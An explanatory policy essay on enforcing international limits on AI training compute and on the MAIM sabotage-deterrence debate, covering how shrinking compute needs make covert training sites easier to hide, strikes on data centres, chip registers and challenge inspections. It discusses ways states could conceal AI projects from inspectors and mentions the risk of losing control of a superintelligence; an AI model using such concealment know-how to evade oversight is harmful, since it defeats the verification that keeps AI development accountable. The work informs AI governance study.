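Proposed agreements often limit the total number of operations used to train a model. Which sites inspectors need to find depends heavily on that limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training above 10^24 operations, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Two other proposals set the limit at 10^27.

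The table shows roughly how long a site would take to reach each limit if its chips ran at 40 per cent of the H100's peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 months | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 15 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 35 hours | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 5 months |

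To exceed the higher limit quickly, a violator would need a site with about 100,000 chips, which would be difficult to hide. A site that fits in a container could exceed the lower limit in five months. Scher and colleagues also propose monitoring groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s, so inspectors could not enforce their treaty just by searching for buildings.

A limit fixed today would also protect less as training methods improved. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents now would need about 11,000 after two years, 1,200 after four and 140 after six. Within six years, the site needed would go from one that is difficult to hide to one with almost no distinctive exterior. Scher and Thiergart warn that the decline could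 be faster if AI takes over much of the research.

Better hardware makes the sites smaller still. The same report estimates that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. Together with better methods, this would cut the power needed for a given result nearly fivefold annually, so a 100-megawatt project would need only about 4 megawatts two years later. A covert project would benefit from better hardware only if it could obtain new chips. Chip tracking could prevent that, but could not stop the project from using better methods on the chips it already had.

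This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of an agreement do. Inspectors can count the chips in a monitored building no matter how few a dangerous model needs. An agreement would therefore depend more and more on how thoroughly inspectors had accounted for chips at the start.

A small covert site might still be far behind the leading projects, which would benefit from the same improvements and have far more chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could concentrate on the largest sites if governments cared only about who had the most capable AI. But if the danger is that anyone could build a model above a certain level of capability, small sites would matter too, because a lead over the covert project would offer little protection.

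## Arguments over striking AI projects that may be partly hidden

A government that fears a rival's AI project, and has no agreement to limit it, might try to destroy it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that this threat could stop any state from racing for dominance, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage its project before it was finished. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their concern is superintelligence, which they define as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Such a system might let a state that alone controlled it dominate all the others, or endanger everyone if that state lost control of it.

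Possible attacks range from hacking that spoils a training run to missile strikes. Data centres have already been attacked in war, as when Iran bombed Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But those were working commercial sites, so Iran did not have to find a hidden project.

### What each premise requires of a target list

Three of MAIM's premises depend on intelligence:

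1. **Rivals can see a dangerous project.** To notice a project that uses hundreds of thousands of chips, a rival may need to watch only the largest sites. To be sure that no such project exists anywhere, it needs a complete list.
2. **Rivals can disable it.** Destroying the largest sites would cause a delay. To end the project, an attacker would have to reach all the chips that could continue it and every copy of the model.
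3. **The threat will be believed.** Here what matters is what the threatened government thinks the attacker knows. A threat of delay is believable with a partial list, but a government confident that it has a secret reserve has less to fear from a threat to end its project.

MAIM's defenders mostly rely on the less demanding versions. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope to delay destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. Iran is a fair example of the results of a strike meant to delay, which included losing track of the most important material.

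The threat of delaying a project may not deter a state from pursuing it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that a state that expects to gain world dominance, or fears that its rival will, would accept a setback and carry on. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but never stopped AI development. The sample was small, and the players had no real data centres at stake.

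Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That is reasonable, but the state would be hiding and hardening its sites as it raced, so the attacker's target list would get worse as the danger grew.

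In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming that the United States leads. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that China would then attack effectively, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The product is about 25 per cent. These are personal judgments, but Delaney usefully defines an effective attack as one that delays American AI development by at least six months, which an attacker could achieve without finding every site.

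### What rivals might fail to see

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the fullest case against the first premise. A government could miss real progress and lose its chance to intervene, or misread ordinary work and start a war. For example, if China stockpiled advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, American officials might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and begin sabotage.

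Arnold's first reason for expecting such errors is that chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress. New algorithms or ways of learning from less data could be equally important, and satellites cannot photograph them. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had spent much less than American developers, released its R1 model in January 2025. Progress could also come faster than spies can report it, and they would have a lot to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, many at several sites. Spying to follow a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its work, so it could raise tensions. The rival might also plant false information to seem further behind than it is.

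MIRI points out that even AI developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and that a model can improve considerably after its main training. Hendrycks has proposed that thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help should be a red line (an act that would trigger sabotage). But AIs that write ordinary software could switch to AI research in the same building, with no new construction visible by satellite.

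AI progress may also never produce an event as clear as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, and might use concealed data centres or spread the work over many places. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, allows that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) may be neither discrete nor observable.

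Suppose all these problems occur together. A team in an ordinary office makes a large advance in methods and trains a model on a modest group of chips that nobody has found. It has a working system before any foreign government understands the first report. Analysts counting cooling fans at the largest data centres would have seen nothing unusual.

Much of this objection would remain even if the attacker had a perfect map of the world's data centres, because the map would not show whether a dangerous project exists or which building houses it. CNAS recommends that American officials rehearse deciding when and how to halt a Chinese AGI project. The exercise would be more informative if the organisers hid some sites from the players and gave them false leads about others.

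### Too large and too leaky to hide

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to learn what the laboratories are doing. They also say that in most projections, automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to react.

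The point about size is convincing for today's largest projects. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard for outsiders to miss, and burying it would help less than burying centrifuges, because its heat would still have to come out at the surface. An attacker could find and destroy the cooling equipment, which would stop the chips even if they survived. But the point does not cover the smaller sites that may be enough once methods improve.

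Leaks are a less dependable source of information because laboratories can fix them. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might advise American companies not to seek the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could see their work. Weaker security would also let those rivals steal the models. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier for foreign spies to penetrate than Chinese ones, which would leave American planners with the poorer target list.

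Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that limit is.

Their defence works only if frightened governments would attack anyway. In that case, agreed warnings and a gradual series of responses are better than panic. If governments would otherwise do nothing, a policy of threatening attack means any misreading could lead to war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Michael Mazarr sees little sign that either Washington or Beijing expects a sudden, decisive shift in power. He thinks superintelligence will probably arrive through many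 small steps and unevenly across fields, but he accepts that leaders might act on a belief in sudden dominance even if the belief is wrong.

### How AI sites differ from nuclear sites

| | Nuclear weapons programme | AI project | For an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A small enrichment plant may use 200 kilowatts | A leading training site uses 100 megawatts or more | AI sites are easier to find, for now |
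| What can survive outside the building | Nuclear material, which people can move but not copy | Trained models, which people can copy almost for free | AI is harder to eliminate after training |
| Civilian use | Some plants also make reactor fuel | Most large data centres serve ordinary customers | AI attacks risk more false alarms and civilian harm |
| Replacement | A state may learn to make centrifuges | Few factories make advanced chips | AI losses are harder to replace if the attacker can cut off supply |

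Because leading projects are concentrated, an attacker could do a lot of damage with a partial list of sites. Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. That is a serious obstacle to striking every site, but a strike meant only to delay might need far fewer targets, since Epoch AI's 96 catalogued data centres hold nearly half of the world's AI compute. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The relevant factories are known, so a list of them could be close to complete. Cutting off new chips would not affect those already in hidden buildings, but it would make them harder to replace.

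Destroying a building may not destroy the capability developed in it. A trained AI model is a set of learned numbers, called weights, stored in computer files. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fit on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. Even an attack during training may leave most of the work intact because, as MIRI notes, developers can go back to an earlier saved version. Israel could wait to strike Syria's reactor until it was nearly complete because the reactor had made no plutonium. But an unfinished AI model may already be useful, and a copy may be in another city.

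Stealing a copy of a rival's model also helps the side that is behind. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal a leading American model under current security. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments that such a theft would reduce the gap between the rivals. Theft would also require much less information than a strike, because a thief needs only one copy of the model, while an attacker has to find every copy. However, a country with few chips could not use a stolen model as widely as the model's owner could.

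Civilian and dangerous uses of AI are hard to tell apart. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors could tell military from civilian work only by looking at algorithms, data and plans that governments and companies want to keep secret. They write that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and facilities that outsiders can observe. This is true of power reactors but understates the difficulty of identifying other nuclear sites. Analysts argued for years over whether Kangson was an enrichment plant or a workshop.

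Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, an attack on AI sites in either country would carry some of the risks of striking North Korea. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. MAIM's supporters would therefore start with limited sabotage, which also gives an attacker a chance to correct its target list. But such sabotage may not do much damage. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's centrifuges, affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have hit.

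Governments might also strike AI sites during a war that began for another reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already started.

The importance of a missed AI site depends on what its AI could do. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would let a state disarm a rival with well-protected nuclear forces. If he is right, a government that fears a rival's project can safely wait for better evidence, because its own nuclear weapons would still protect it from conquest. Karl Mueller of RAND cautions in the same volume that leaders will act on what they believe AI can do, whether or not they are right.

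### If 1 per cent of the chips survive

Suppose a country has 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly China's total at the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI's figures. An attacker destroys every chip it can locate, and 20,000 survive at hidden sites. Judged by average damage, the strike is a great success because it removes 99 per cent of the chips.

This measure is right if a country's capability is proportional to its total compute. In that case, a country that could run a million AI workers before the attack could run 10,000 afterwards. American companies' roughly 14 million H100-equivalents would outnumber the hidden chips by about 700 to one. Those chips might still be enough for a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory, but they could not sustain a bid for economic or military dominance, so the attacker would not have needed a complete list.

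Capability may fall more slowly than compute. If each tenfold reduction in compute lowers capability by the same amount, a 99 per cent loss, which is two such reductions, lowers it by twice that amount. The country would be well behind, but much closer to its old position than one would expect from the number of chips lost.

The result is very different if the danger begins once anyone trains a model above a fixed threshold. The table shows how long training would take if the surviving chips could run together at 40 per cent of peak speed.

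| Operations needed | With all 2 million chips | With 20,000 hidden chips | With 20,000 chips and improving methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 17 hours | 2.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 10^27 | 7 days | 2 years | 1.6 years |
| 10^28 | 2.4 months | 20 years | 3.7 years |

The last column assumes that better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, and that the hidden team picks the best time to start. If a run would take T years with today's methods, a team that waits t years finishes after t + T/3^t years. Waiting helps only if the run would otherwise take more than about 11 months. For the highest threshold, the team finishes soonest by waiting 2.8 years and then training for 11 months.

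The same strike therefore gains less than three months if the threshold is 10^26 operations, but more than three years if it is 10^28. To gain two years at the lowest threshold with today's methods, the attacker would have to destroy all but about 2,000 chips, or 0.1 per cent of the original stock. Nobody knows where a dangerous threshold would be, so a planner could not predict how much time a strike would gain.

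The outlook is worse if the country had already trained the dangerous model and kept a copy. If each running copy needed 16 chips, the surviving chips could run 1,250 copies at once, and the strike would gain no time.

Supporters of MAIM worry both that one state will dominate the others and that someone will lose control of a superintelligence. The risk of dominance depends mainly on the gap between states, which a strike on the largest sites could narrow. Loss of control is closer to the threshold case, because a small hidden project could cause the disaster even if it was far behind. MAIM is therefore better suited to preventing dominance than to preventing a loss of control.

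### Inspections, chip registers and challenge visits

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect states to rely on spying forever. They argue that the threat of sabotage would give a government leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the government would be threatening to punish conduct it could not detect without inspections. The government could instead threaten other targets it can see, but that would be a form of blackmail and could lead to a wider war. American officials obtained a visit to Kumchang-ri through months of talks and, probably, food aid.

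MIRI would instead draw the red lines earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could then detect a violation more easily and would have more time to respond, but governments would also have to restrict a lot of harmless and useful AI.

An inspection agreement would need different measures for declared sites, missing chips and suspicious buildings.

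At declared sites, inspectors would have to show that the chips were doing only permitted work, without learning the owner's secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja are encouraged by early research on AI-assisted inspection and on ways to verify where chips are. Arnold objects that the AI tools do not exist yet and may come too late. Even perfect inspections of declared sites would not reveal undeclared ones.

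Inspectors would have to establish that a chip register was complete by comparing the number of chips made with the number in monitored sites and accounting for those that had broken. For chips made before the agreement, they would depend on sales records and the owners' honesty. To rule out the 20,000 hidden chips in the example, the count for that country would have to be accurate to within 1 per cent. In a register of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, a 1 per cent error would be 200,000, enough for ten such projects.

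Challenge visits, in which inspectors go to an undeclared site at short notice, could settle suspicions only if they happened before anyone had time to remove the evidence. A site with 1,000 chips might have 125 servers weighing about 16 tonnes, which one large lorry could take away. The power lines and cooling equipment would be harder to remove, but they would not prove what had been there. A nine-month wait like the one at Kumchang-ri would make a visit almost useless.

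Inspectors might not need to check every suspicious building to catch a violator. If the 20,000 hidden chips were in 20 buildings among 2,000 suspicious ones, 100 random visits would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. Finding one would prove cheating, though 19 sites might remain. A state might also refuse inspections. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon. North Korea refused, and the next month announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request challenge inspections, but none did so in its first 25 years.

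Vaynman and Volpe expect states to reject intrusive inspection of AI. They propose that leading governments and companies form a cartel that would require military AI to use distinctive hardware, safety procedures or digital markings. This could make it easier to tell what a known system is for. It would not help much with a secret project, because its owner would have good reason to leave the markings off.

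#### Hiding AI sites for protection

Some RAND researchers would rather give rivals less reason to attack AI sites. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States harden, disperse and conceal parts of its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes making the AI industry resilient enough that a rival would gain little by attacking it.

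Concealment would work against the inspection proposals. Foreign analysts could not tell chips that a government had hidden for protection from chips it had hidden to break an agreement. Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, which would be harder if China followed the same advice. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot both protect its AI as fully as possible and reassure rivals by leaving it vulnerable.

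Spare capacity, backup power and stronger buildings do not have the same drawback. A government could declare all its sites, let inspectors count the chips, and still make the sites hard to disable. Rivals would then know where the sites were but have less reason to attack them. They would also be less able to enforce an agreement militarily, which is why supporters of MAIM want data centres to stay vulnerable.
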